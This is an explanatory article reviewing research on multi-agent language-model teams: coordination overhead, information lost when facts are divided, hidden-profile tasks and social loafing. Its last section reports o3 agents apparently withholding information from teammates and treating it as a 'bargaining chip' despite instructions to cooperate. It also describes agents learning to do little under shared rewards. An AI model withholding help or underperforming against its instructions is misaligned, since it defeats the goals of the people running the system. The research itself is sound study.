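Teams also solve some questions that single agents miss. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 389 of 1,175 questions correctly as a single agent and 337 as a sequential team, but 72 of the team's correct answers were to questions the single agent got wrong. Always picking the better of the two answers would give 461 correct answers, but would require running both. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities per question, which led it to some answers the single agent never considered but made it miss others that the single agent found.

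### Kim and colleagues' experiment

Tran and Kiela's agents had no tools. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with tools on tasks that require many interactions with an environment. The December 2025 preprint covered 180 configurations, each a combination of model, team structure and benchmark. The final article, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

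The experiment compared a single agent with four kinds of team, most of which had three or four agents:

- In an independent team, agents work without communicating, and a final step combines their outputs without checking them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs three workers and reviews their results.
- In a decentralised team, all agents exchange arguments over several rounds and then settle on an answer.
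- In a hybrid team, workers have an orchestrator but can also contact one another.

Kim and colleagues define coordination overhead as

(T_team − T_single) / T_single × 100%

The reported overhead is the percentage by which a team's number of turns exceeds a single agent's. A centralised team averaged 27.7 turns and a single agent 7.2, so the team's overhead was 285 per cent. Error amplification is the team's error rate divided by the single agent's, so a value above 1 means that the team makes more errors.

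| | Single | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Overhead | 0% | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

On average, the three kinds of team that communicated did about as well as a single agent but took 3.6 to 6.2 times as many turns.

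The error amplification ratio of 17.2 comes from an analysis of the text in the agents' traces, and the latest version of the preprint labels it a trace-level measure to distinguish it from task failure. Single agents failed 53.4 per cent of tasks and independent teams failed 63.0 per cent, or 1.18 times as many. Even a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.87 times as many as a single agent.

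Kim and colleagues also report that teams with some form of checking reduced factual errors by 22.7 per cent on average, while independent teams increased them by 4.6 per cent. In both sets of figures, teams that check their work do better than teams that do not, but the two sets are inconsistent on whether checked teams make more errors than a single agent.

### Results by task

The averages conceal large differences between tasks. The table shows the single agent's success rate on the four original benchmarks and each team's relative change from it:

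| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for financial analysts) | 34.9% | +81% | +75% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across websites) | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1% | +6% | −11% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50% | −41% | −70% |

The centralised team gained 28 percentage points on Finance Agent and lost 29 on PlanCraft. Hybrid teams gained 73 per cent on Finance Agent and lost 39 per cent on PlanCraft.

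Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the work divides. On a finance question, one agent can study revenue while others study costs and competitors, and the orchestrator combines their findings. In PlanCraft, every crafting step changes the inventory that the next step depends on. Agents can't work on different steps at the same time, so discussion uses the budget without saving work. Steiner's task types would not have predicted the difference, since one wrong step can spoil the result in either task.

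A complexity score doesn't separate the two either. Kim and colleagues rate Finance Agent at 0.407 and PlanCraft at 0.419 on a scale from 0 to 1. The latest version of their paper also bases the score partly on how much teams lost on each benchmark, so the score can't independently predict those losses.

Kim and colleagues state that they matched total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial, but it is unclear how equal the budgets were. Single agents could take at most 10 steps, whereas a centralised team could run five rounds in which each of three workers took three steps, or 45 steps in total. Single agents also achieved 3.1 times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as centralised teams, with almost the same success rate, which would be impossible if they had used the same number of tokens.

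If the teams did have more resources than the single agent, their losses on PlanCraft are even stronger evidence against using teams for sequential tasks. Their gains on Finance Agent are also harder to interpret, because a single agent limited to 10 steps might have done better with more steps.

### The threshold

The preprint's best-known claim is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. Kim and colleagues derived this number from a statistical model of success rates. In that model, the effect of adding agents, on a logarithmic scale, is

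0.063 − 0.408 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate in standardised units. The effect is zero when P is 0.063/0.408 ≈ 0.154, which they convert to a success rate of about 45 per cent. Below that rate the model predicts a benefit from extra agents, and above it a loss.

A team should help less when a single agent already performs well. If the agent succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks, a team can raise the success rate by at most 20 percentage points, and handoffs can cause failures on tasks that the agent would have completed alone.

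However, the original four benchmarks cannot isolate this effect. PlanCraft lies above the threshold, but its steps also have to happen in order, and either fact could explain why teams did badly. Workbench lies well above the threshold, but the decentralised team still gained slightly.

Kim and colleagues then tested the threshold on two more benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks). They report that it correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. However, each score comes from only 20 tasks and has a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

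In 17 of the 18 combinations listed in the latest preprint, the best of the four kinds of team beats the single agent if the single agent scores below 45 per cent, and does not otherwise. Picking the best of four noisy scores favours the teams, and three of their wins are by one task out of 20. When the average of the four teams is used instead of the best, the rule holds in 15 combinations.

In the same scores, centralised teams did worse than the single agent in all nine combinations where the single agent reached the 45 per cent threshold. In the nine below it, they did better in five, equally well in two and worse in two. A high single-agent score is therefore a fairly good reason not to add an orchestrator, but a low score is only a reason to try one. Chance may exaggerate the pattern somewhat, since a single agent that does well on its 20 tasks by luck is more likely both to reach the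 threshold and to beat the teams.

### What changed between the versions

The preprint presented its statistical model as a general law of agent systems. The later analysis weakens much of that claim:

| Claim | Preprint, 180 configurations | Later versions, 260 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation the model explains in held-out configurations (R²) | 0.513 | 0.373, or 0.413 with a different measure of capability |
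| A single agent's success predicts success in general | p < 0.001 | p = 0.004 |
| Extra agents help less when the single agent does well | p < 0.001 | p = 0.105 |
| Effects of team efficiency depend on the number of tools | p < 0.001 | p = 0.205 |
| Errors do more harm in tasks with many tools | p = 0.007 | p = 0.332, with the sign reversed |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if no real effect existed, and researchers conventionally require it to be below 0.05. The later values in the second, third and fourth rows account for the 260 configurations coming from only six benchmarks. Results on the same benchmark tend to be similar, so the 260 configurations provide much less evidence than 260 independent experiments would.

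Kim and colleagues conclude that capability saturation is their most robust finding because the coefficient for the single agent's success rate survives this correction. But in the preprint that coefficient was positive, which mainly means that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for a team. The claim that extra agents help less on such tasks depends on a different coefficient, the one with a p-value of 0.105. The relationship between error amplification and success also varies with the single agent's success rate, and this related effect does survive the correction, with a p-value of 0.030.

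It is also hard to tell from the model why teams fail. The later analysis gives each of the five structures a single value for overhead, error amplification and every other coordination measure, and uses the same values for every benchmark. Five values of each measure are too few to separate the harm done by overhead from the harm done by errors.

Both versions report that the statistical model picks the best structure for 87 per cent of held-out configurations, which come from benchmarks it has already seen. When Kim and colleagues tested three newer language models on BrowseComp-Plus, the statistical model predicted that hybrid teams would be best for all three, but they were best for none. The preprint also claimed an R² of 0.89 on unseen types of task, whereas the latest version emphasises how hard it is to predict success rates on such tasks.

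Kim and colleagues describe the 45 per cent threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". The large gains on Finance Agent and losses on PlanCraft are the most informative results, although each comes from one benchmark. The evidence is much weaker for the exact threshold and for the explanations based on tools.

### When a leader slows down a strong team

*COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) gave teams equal time rather than equal numbers of tokens. The agents explored a grid world, gathered resources and crafted tools. More advanced resources earned more points but required better tools and several agents acting together. The more time agents spent thinking or waiting for messages, the fewer steps they could take.

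Three agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 809 on average when they could not communicate. When one of them led the other two, the average fell to 267. The team with a leader completed 68 steps per run instead of 100 and earned less than half as many points per step. The most valuable resources come late in the game, so missing the final steps may lower the score more than missing earlier ones would.

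The leader did improve coordination in one respect, reducing failures caused by missing tools or other prerequisites from 24 to 11 per cent. Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents' independent plans were already good enough that synchronising them was not worth the time.

Weaker models sometimes benefited from a leader. In teams of six, the score rose with a leader from 87 to 142 for GPT-5.4 mini and from 33 to 51 for the open-weight model Llama 4 Scout. In teams of three, both models did worse with a leader, so weakness alone doesn't explain the benefit.

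The size of the drop from 809 to 267 is uncertain because each average comes from five runs, with standard deviations of 406 and 174. Six GPT-5.4 agents showed a similar drop, from 691 to 230. The experiment measures the effect of adding a leader to an existing team. Yang and colleagues did not test one agent working alone, so the results don't show that one agent would have beaten three.

### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

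The strongest recent case for coordinated teams comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026). The company had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. All received the same prompt, and each had its own virtual machine. They shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings, and submitted them to a separate agent that decided whether each flaw was new and valid.

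Anthropic compared coordinated agents with agents that worked in parallel without communicating, each on an assigned section of code. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated agents found 266 flaws and the others found 21.

The two groups had different budgets. The coordinated agents used 27 million tokens and the independent ones used 6.5 million. The coordinated agents found about 9.9 flaws per million tokens and the independent agents 3.2, so their advantage shrinks from almost thirteenfold in total to threefold per token.

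The independent and coordinated agents also searched different code. Anthropic told the independent agents to look in the core directories of each project, while the coordinated agents could search wherever they expected to find flaws most easily. About half of the 266 flaws the coordinated agents found were outside the core directories. When Anthropic counted only flaws inside those directories, the two methods appeared to use a similar number of tokens per flaw.

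Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the coordinated agents missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Anthropic regards the methods as largely complementary. Assigning sections of code ensures that an agent examines each one, while agents that choose for themselves can focus on promising sections and skip others.

The coordinated agents' freedom to choose where to look could explain the difference, so the experiment doesn't show that communication made the search more efficient. Anthropic could separate the two effects by letting independent agents choose their own targets with the same 27 million tokens. Some of these agents would probably find the same flaws, which a forum might prevent. The coordinated agents also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic predicts that such coordination will eventually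 outperform uncoordinated search.

Neither group was a single agent. Both methods rely on agents being able to find flaws separately, so that an agent that misses one does not spoil another's work. Anthropic got much worse results when it asked groups of agents to spend 12 hours building a playable fantasy game together, because the parts of a game depend on one another. The games were poor whether the agents organised themselves, received set roles or worked under a chief executive, although Anthropic attributes this partly to the models' poor taste in games.

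### Work that suits a team

A team has the clearest advantage on parallel work when the parts need little information from one another and the lead agent can combine the results with little effort. Finance questions and searches for flaws come close to meeting these conditions.

A team can also save tokens when there is a lot to read. Suppose an agent has to compare ten reports of 50,000 tokens each. If it reads one per turn and keeps them all in its context window, it processes 50,000 tokens on the first turn, 100,000 on the second and 500,000 on the tenth, or 2.75 million in total. If ten workers each read one report, they process 500,000 tokens in total. If each returns a 2,000-token summary, the lead agent reads only 20,000 more.

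Caching reduces the price of rereading, but it doesn't enlarge the context window. If the window holds 300,000 tokens, the single agent cannot fit all ten reports in it at once. It can still take notes on each report and clear its context before opening the next. This uses about as many tokens as a team of workers would, and the notes lose details just as the workers' summaries do. The team's remaining advantage is then speed, because ten workers can read at the same time.

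The choice between a team and a single agent also depends on what the agents have to do with the reports. If the task is to list each company's revenue, short summaries are enough. But suppose the task depends on an inconsistency between a footnote in the second report and a table in the ninth. Ten agents that each read one report may all leave it out of their summaries, while an agent with both reports in its context is more likely to notice it.

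A team that helps one model may be unnecessary for the model that replaces it. On Kim and colleagues' 20 software repairs, an orchestrator and workers raised the success rate of GPT-5 nano, a small model, from 5 to 35 per cent. With the full GPT-5, the single agent scored 65 per cent and the centralised team 60. That difference is only one task, but a developer who moved from the small model to the large one would have little reason to keep paying for the orchestrator. Developers can check for this by retesting the single agent with the team's full budget whenever they change models.

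## How much is lost when the facts are divided among agents?

An orchestrator divides information whenever it divides a task. Each worker reads its own files and runs its own tests, and the orchestrator learns what the worker found only from its report.

A report leaves out some of what its sender knows. If the tennis club's storage worker doesn't mention that the old records list courts by name, the page worker has no reason to suspect it and is unlikely to ask. Forwarding everything would avoid such omissions, but Anthropic notes that for agents, passing on context takes about as many resources as acting on it.

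Researchers measure the loss by dividing the facts of a problem among several agents and comparing their result with that of one agent that has all the facts.

### Two halves of a maze

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 language models on mazes with six rows and six columns. Two copies of a model each received a map on which question marks hid about half the cells. Together, the two maps showed the whole maze. The agents could write to each other in any form they liked, but they had to agree on every move. Their score was

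(a − b)/a

where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still to go from their last valid position. A pair that gets stuck two steps before the end of an eight-step route scores 0.75.

Nearly every model scored lower when paired with a copy of itself than when working alone. In one run with Grok 3, the first agent gave positions as (row, column) without saying so, and the second used (column, row). The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which are written the same way in both systems, so neither agent noticed the mismatch. The second agent then reported a wall at (1,2), which the first misread as row 1, column 2. The first agent's map showed an open path there, but the agent deferred to its partner, and the two agreed to move to (2,1), where the wall actually was.

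### The collaboration tax

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, extended this method to 32 kinds of puzzle and 11 models from seven providers. They define the tax as

tax = score of one agent with the whole puzzle − score of two copies with half each

Neither half is enough to solve the puzzle. Spatial puzzles involve mazes and routes, relational puzzles involve networks and family trees, and constraint puzzles involve timetables, seating plans and logic grids. Each model attempted each puzzle type 50 times in each condition, and a program scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The single agent could revise its answer once, while a pair could exchange messages up to 50 times.

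| Average score | Spatial | Relational | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, whole puzzle | 0.748 | 0.897 | 0.867 |
| One agent, both halves | 0.699 | 0.869 | 0.841 |
| Two agents, one half each | 0.426 | 0.697 | 0.738 |

On average, pairs scored 28 per cent lower than the single agent. The gap was 44 per cent on spatial puzzles, 24 per cent on relational ones and 15 per cent on constraint puzzles.

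The middle row tests whether splitting the information into two pieces was enough on its own to make the puzzles harder. A single agent that received both pieces, in the same incomplete form the pair received, lost only 0.03 to 0.05 points. Between 80 and 86 per cent of the tax therefore came from dividing the pieces between two agents that had to communicate. This part is close to process loss in Steiner's sense, since a perfectly coordinated pair could do whatever one agent can do with both pieces.

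Sun and colleagues chose puzzles that one agent should be able to solve, but while GPT-5 scored 0.99 alone, GPT-4o mini scored only 0.58. Two copies of a weak model may fail because neither could solve the puzzle even with all the facts, so comparing them with one agent that holds both halves is more informative than the tax alone.

### Where the conversations fail

Sun and colleagues had a language model describe what went wrong in 700 failures. They sorted the descriptions into 16 themes and then into four stages of a conversation: making claims that have a source, asking for missing facts, combining both views, and recomputing the answer before accepting it.

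A copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed at the first stage when it swapped rows and columns while reading its own street map and reported walls that did not exist. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, which influenced the route they agreed on.

Two copies of GPT-4o mini each held six clues to a logic puzzle. They took turns announcing clues for seven messages, but neither asked the other for a specific fact, and they filled in only 1 of 12 cells correctly.

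A pair of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents ended a maze run after four messages, having agreed on a single move and never combined their views. In another run, a DeepSeek agent drew a combined map, but it marked a cell as a wall and a few lines later described the same cell as open. It ended the conversation in that message, so its partner had no chance to recompute the route.

Of the failed conversations, 67 per cent lacked two or more of these steps, while 13 per cent contained all four. A language model labelled the steps, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of four human experts on a sample of 100 conversations, though less well for recomputation than for the other steps.

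Because the failures overlap, Sun and colleagues used prompts to test which of them matter. They instructed agents to cite a source for every number, ask a specific question in their second message, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and recompute the partner's answer before accepting it. Together, these instructions recovered 38 per cent of the loss, with a margin of error of 14 points. The researchers then removed one instruction at a time:

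| Instructions in the prompt | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|
| All four | 38% |
| Without citing sources | 28% |
| Without asking a question | 18% |
| Without combining views | 36% |
| Without recomputing | 10% |

Failure to combine views was the best single predictor of a large loss, but removing the instruction to combine them made almost no difference. This may be because an agent that has to recompute its partner's answer needs to combine the views anyway. The margins of error are wide, so only the effect of recomputation is clear.

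The pairs recovered some quality, but with more coordination overhead, since their conversations became 43 per cent longer in characters despite taking fewer turns. The absolute gain is uncertain because Sun and colleagues report an average gain of 0.079 in one analysis and a rise from 0.402 to 0.439 in another.

The experiment covers only pairs of equals working on artificial puzzles, but Sun and colleagues suggest how the same failures might look in programming. An agent might invent a function that does not exist, guess what another agent's code returns, start editing before any agent has said how the changes fit together, or approve a change because its description sounds confident. They don't claim to know which would be most common.

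### Who opens the conversation

Davidson and colleagues found that which model sends the first message can affect a pair's score. Pairs of OpenAI's o3 scored 0.88 on the mazes, and pairs of the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39. A mixed pair scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did.

When o3 started the conversation, it listed its map cell by cell, explained its coordinates and asked about specific hidden cells. In one conversation that GPT-4.1 mini started by suggesting a move to the right, o3 partly adopted its partner's style and planned a few moves ahead instead of first establishing the whole map.

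The researchers also had o3 write only the opening message before a weaker model took over, which substantially improved the scores of both weaker models they tested. Since o3 had seen only half the maze, its message could not have contained the solution. When two weak models started the conversation, bringing in o3 later helped less. An orchestrator is well placed to use this effect because it writes the first message to every worker and can define the terms and formats they should use.

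However, the mixed pairs in Sun and colleagues' experiment did not do better when the stronger model opened. GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.71 when GPT-5 opened and 0.76 when GPT-4.1 nano did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.73 whichever opened. The benefit of a strong opening may therefore be largest in tasks such as mazes, where success depends on agreeing on a coordinate system early.

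### From two agents to a hundred

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, studied larger teams. They divided the data for 30 computing tasks equally among 2 to 100 agents, which could send messages or share files. The tasks have three levels:

- On Level I, each agent can process its own data and pass on a short result, as when a team looks for the largest number.
- On Level II, agents depend mainly on their neighbours, as when they compute a running total across several lists.
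- On Level III, any agent may need data from any other, as when they sort all the numbers.

The relative coordination cost is

1 − (success rate of k agents / success rate of one agent with all the data)

The table gives the success rates of one agent and of the team for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, with the relative cost in brackets:

| Agents | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
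| 2 | 97% → 82% (15%) | 90% → 62% (31%) | 80% → 41% (49%) |
| 10 | 77% → 51% (33%) | 73% → 22% (70%) | 60% → 9% (85%) |
| 50 | 33% → 18% (46%) | 30% → 6% (80%) | 27% → 0% (100%) |
| 100 | 20% → 10% (50%) | 13% → 5% (62%) | 10% → 0% (100%) |

The success rate of two agents was between 15 and 49 per cent lower than that of a single agent. With fifty agents, it was 80 per cent lower on Level II and zero on Level III.

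These percentages exaggerate how much the loss grows. The total amount of data increases with the number of agents, so the single agent also does much worse in the lower rows. On Level II, the success rate was 28 percentage points below the single agent's with two agents and 24 points below with fifty. The relative loss rose from 31 to 80 per cent because the single agent's own success rate dropped from 90 to 30 per cent.

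The single agent remained ahead at every team size, even though dividing the data is supposed to help most when there is too much of it for one agent. This is partly because the success rate is the share of agents that submit the correct answer, so every member needs to know the full result, whereas in an orchestrator team only the lead needs to know it.

A lead agent can become a bottleneck, though. When the task was to find the largest number, agents often sent their results to one member without being told to, and this worked well. On Level III tasks, such leaders made results worse, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the volume of data the leaders had to process.

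Liu and colleagues' logs only partly support their conclusion that agents communicate competently but fail to integrate what they learn. In 37 per cent of the runs they examined, agents submitted answers before collecting enough information; one agent had contacted only 28 of 100 agents. In 29 per cent of runs, agents had all the data but miscalculated, and in 30 per cent, teams failed to agree on an answer. Gathering the information was therefore at least as large a problem as using it. The experiment covered only three models, all open-weight.

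### Hidden profiles

In the mazes, question marks show each agent what it is missing. An agent on a real project often has no such sign, so it may not realise that its colleagues lack a fact it has, or that they have one it needs.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, studied this problem in people. In their example, three people choose between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, and all are equally convincing. Each person knows all four facts for B but only three for A, one that everyone knows and two that nobody else has. Each person's facts therefore favour B by four to three, although the group's combined facts favour A by seven to four. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the better option becomes visible only when people pool what they know.

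Stasser and Titus argued that discussion tends not to correct the mistake. A fact that three people know has three chances to come up, while a fact known to one person has only one. Suppose each person mentions any given fact with probability 0.3. A shared fact then comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66, and an unshared one with probability 0.3. On average, the discussion includes 2.6 of the four facts for B and 2.5 of the seven for A. After the discussion, a person who remembers everything has about 4.2 facts for A and 4 for B, nearly a tie. People also prefer to mention facts that support the option they already favour, which biases the discussion further towards B.

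In the experiment, groups of four students chose among three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight positive attributes and the others had four each. Some groups received complete profiles, while in others each student saw only two of A's positive attributes but all four of A's negative ones. Groups with complete profiles chose A 83 per cent of the time, according to a textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. Groups with divided information tended to choose whichever candidate most members had preferred at the start. Students' recall afterwards indicated that discussion had reinforced their distorted views of the candidates.

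Later studies confirmed the effect. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, which found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were divided among members than when every member had all of them.

### Hidden profiles with agents

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such problems. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate people. The shared facts make a town across a bridge look attractive. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge, but together they do.

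Across 15 models, groups averaged 30.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts. On three of the problems, Li and colleagues also tested people:

| Accuracy | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts divided, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Facts divided, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| All facts, before discussion | 60.4% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts but worse when it had to get them from others. Its groups ended 50 points below fully informed agents, while human groups ended 22 points below fully informed people.

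To test whether agents were failing to share facts or failing to reason from them, Li and colleagues forced every agent to disclose all its information in the first round. On 18 problems, accuracy rose from 4 to 93 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 98 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the agents could use the facts once they had them. Telling agents to share everything, without forcing them to, raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to only 47 per cent on the original three problems.

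These agents failed mainly to share information, whereas many of those in Silo-Bench also failed at calculation. The difference is plausible because combining a few sentences about a bridge is easier than sorting numbers held by fifty agents. If workers share everything they have, their reports take up space in the lead agent's context, and the amount is small only when each worker has little information.

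Anthropic ran its own version in August 2026. In each episode, a group of four agents discussed two options in a decision such as hiring, investing or buying property, and then voted. Each model took part in 400 episodes. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85 per cent of them, while groups of the other models did so in only 17 to 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

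The weaker groups did worse than a coin toss between the two options because their shared facts pointed to the wrong one. An orchestrator could face the same problem if three workers compare two payment services for the tennis club. All three read the same favourable overview of the first service, and each finds a different drawback. If their reports emphasise what they have in common, the orchestrator receives three recommendations for the first service, even though it is the worse one, and may take them for independent confirmation.

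### Do better models remove the loss?

Stronger models often lose less. Sun and colleagues report that the weakest models lost about half their score when working in pairs, while GPT-5 scored 0.99 alone and 0.93 with a copy of itself, a loss of about 6 per cent. On constraint puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs than alone. Mythos 5's result on hidden profiles is consistent with this pattern, and Anthropic says that performance on these tasks rises with model intelligence.

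But models that solve problems well alone do not necessarily share information well. On HiddenBench, groups of GPT-5 variants did not perform substantially better than groups of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, although the GPT-5 variants reasoned better when they had all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67 per cent in groups, 31 points below its accuracy with full information. Li and colleagues conclude that neither a model's size nor its individual reasoning reliably predicts how well its groups perform.

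GPT-5's contrasting results suggest that the kind of task matters. An agent with half a maze can see what to ask for, but an agent in a hidden-profile task has to suspect that others know something it doesn't. Even when Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed, accuracy rose only from 23 to 37 per cent. Agents may also defer to the majority after hearing a fact that contradicts its view.

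Mythos 5's results show that a model can overcome most of the loss without special instructions about who should speak or what to share. Its large advantage over the other models could come from general reasoning ability, training that involved other agents, or both, and Anthropic's comparison does not separate them. Mythos 5's groups still chose wrongly in about 15 per cent of cases, although they had all the necessary facts between them.

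Changing how agents converse can help as much as changing the model. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, added a controller that decides which agent speaks next and what it should do. If the agents repeat themselves, for example, the controller asks the one that has spoken least for a relevant fact that nobody has mentioned. Across 12 models on HiddenBench, average accuracy was 0.26 when agents spoke in a fixed order. A controller with simple fixed rules raised it to 0.83. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, improved from 0.15 to 0.91.

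The small model's groups also beat the 0.63 that Qwen3-8B achieved with all the facts. But agents in that comparison answered without any discussion, so the result doesn't show that dividing the facts helps. Agents asked for an unmentioned fact also learn that such facts may exist, which makes the task easier. To choose an intervention well, the system may try every possible one and have all the agents update their beliefs after each, before it keeps a single message. A developer would have to weigh the cost of those extra model calls against that of using a stronger model or giving one agent all the facts.

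## Do AI agents in groups hold back, defer and conform as people do?

In many failed discussions of hidden profiles, an agent had a decisive fact and never mentioned it. People in groups also withhold information, make less effort and go along with the majority. Psychologists have explanations for this, but agents may behave the same way for different reasons, in which case a remedy that works on people may have no effect on agents.

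### Social loafing in people

Latane and colleagues had students clap and shout as loudly as they could, alone and in groups. In one condition, students wore blindfolds and headphones and shouted alone while believing that others were shouting too. They shouted at 82 per cent of their solo intensity when they believed they had one partner, and at 74 per cent when they believed they had five.

Real groups did worse, with pairs reaching 71 per cent of their combined capacity and groups of six only 40 per cent, according to Psychology Notes HQ's *Social Loafing*. Reduced effort explains about 26 of the 60 points lost by groups of six, though this split is rough because the two sets of figures come from separate experiments. Latane and colleagues concluded that loafing adds to the losses from poor coordination.

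One explanation, as with the rope-pullers, is that nobody can tell how much each person contributes. People may also think the group doesn't need them. Or they may refuse to work hard for colleagues who seem to be making little effort, which psychologists call the sucker effect. Participants in the clapping studies generally didn't think they were loafing.

In 1993, the psychologists Steven Karau and Kipling Williams combined 78 studies in a meta-analysis and proposed the Collective Effort Model:

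motivation = expectancy × instrumentality × valence

Expectancy is how strongly a person believes that effort will improve their performance. Instrumentality is how strongly they believe that performance will bring about some outcome, and valence is how much they value that outcome. Suppose a student shouting alone has values of 0.9, 0.9 and 1, which multiply to give a motivation of 0.81. In a group of ten, shouting harder still makes her louder but barely changes the group's total volume, so instrumentality might fall to 0.2 and motivation to 0.18. Because the terms multiply, a person who thinks their contribution won't affect the result will have little motivation even if they care about it.

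The model fits Karau and Williams's finding that people loaf more when they expect their co-workers to perform well. People loafed less among acquaintances, and not at all in groups they valued highly.

### Could a model loaf?

Some of these causes don't apply to AI agents. For example, an agent can't go unnoticed in a group as a student can, because its trace records everything it does.

The feeling of being dispensable carries over to agents more easily, because an agent can infer that it isn't needed. If its instructions mention three colleagues, it may skip testing the tennis club's booking rules because it assumes one of them will do it. A developer could fix this by assigning the tests to a particular agent. Making each member's contribution visible, a common remedy for loafing in people, might not help.

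Training could also produce something like loafing. If a developer trains several agents together and gives each the team's reward, an agent gets credit for work it did not do. Once one agent has learned the task, a second agent that tries things out may mostly get in the way and lower the shared reward, so it learns to do very little. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem. People loaf partly for a similar reason, because the outcome depends too little on what each person does. Copies of a model trained alone would not have this problem, though they could still imitate loafing from human text.

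Sham groups could help separate these causes. If an agent does less in a sham group only when its instructions don't make clear which work is its own, it was probably relying on the imaginary colleagues.

### Help that costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether agents help one another when they lose nothing by helping. Ten agents running the same model worked for a fictional company for 20 rounds. Each agent started with a different set of information, drawn from 100 pieces such as a department's budget. Every agent always had two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces, and a public directory showed who held what. Agents could request and send as many pieces as they liked, and the sender always kept a copy.

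The agents had instructions to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate. Revenue from a task went only to the agent that submitted it, so an agent neither gained nor lost by sending others what they requested. An agent can request everything it needs in one round and submit both its tasks in the next, so ten agents can complete about 200 tasks in 20 rounds (10 agents × 2 tasks × 10 two-round cycles). A scripted team that followed this policy completed 204.

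Low scores could mean that agents refuse to help or that they play badly. To separate the two, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, software requested every missing piece from its holders, so agents could not fail by forgetting to ask. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, so agents could not fail by withholding. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the scripted team's total. The last column gives the share of the agents' private reasoning notes that mentioned withholding, bargaining or putting their own tasks first:

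| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated | Notes on withholding or bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | 0.1% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 39.3% |
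| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 0.3% |

OpenAI's o3 reached 95 per cent when it only had to ask for information and submit tasks, but 15 per cent when it had to supply the information. It may have been holding information back deliberately. In their notes, one o3 agent described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although the game did not reward bargaining, and another planned to wait for replies before sending anything. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but asked for too little.

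Yadav and colleagues also classify o3-mini and GPT-5 mini as unwilling, but the evidence against o3-mini is weak. Bargaining almost never appeared in its notes, and it did three times better with nothing automated than with automated requests. If it were simply unwilling to share, extra requests should not have made it do worse. The software sent requests to the listed holders every round, and the volume of messages may have overwhelmed the agents.

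When requests were automated, agents still had to submit their own tasks. o3-mini submitted only 61 per cent of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, and o3 submitted 43 per cent. An agent that fails to submit a finished task isn't withholding anything, so the low scores in this condition reflect confusion as well as refusal. For o3, the notes are better evidence of unwillingness than the score.

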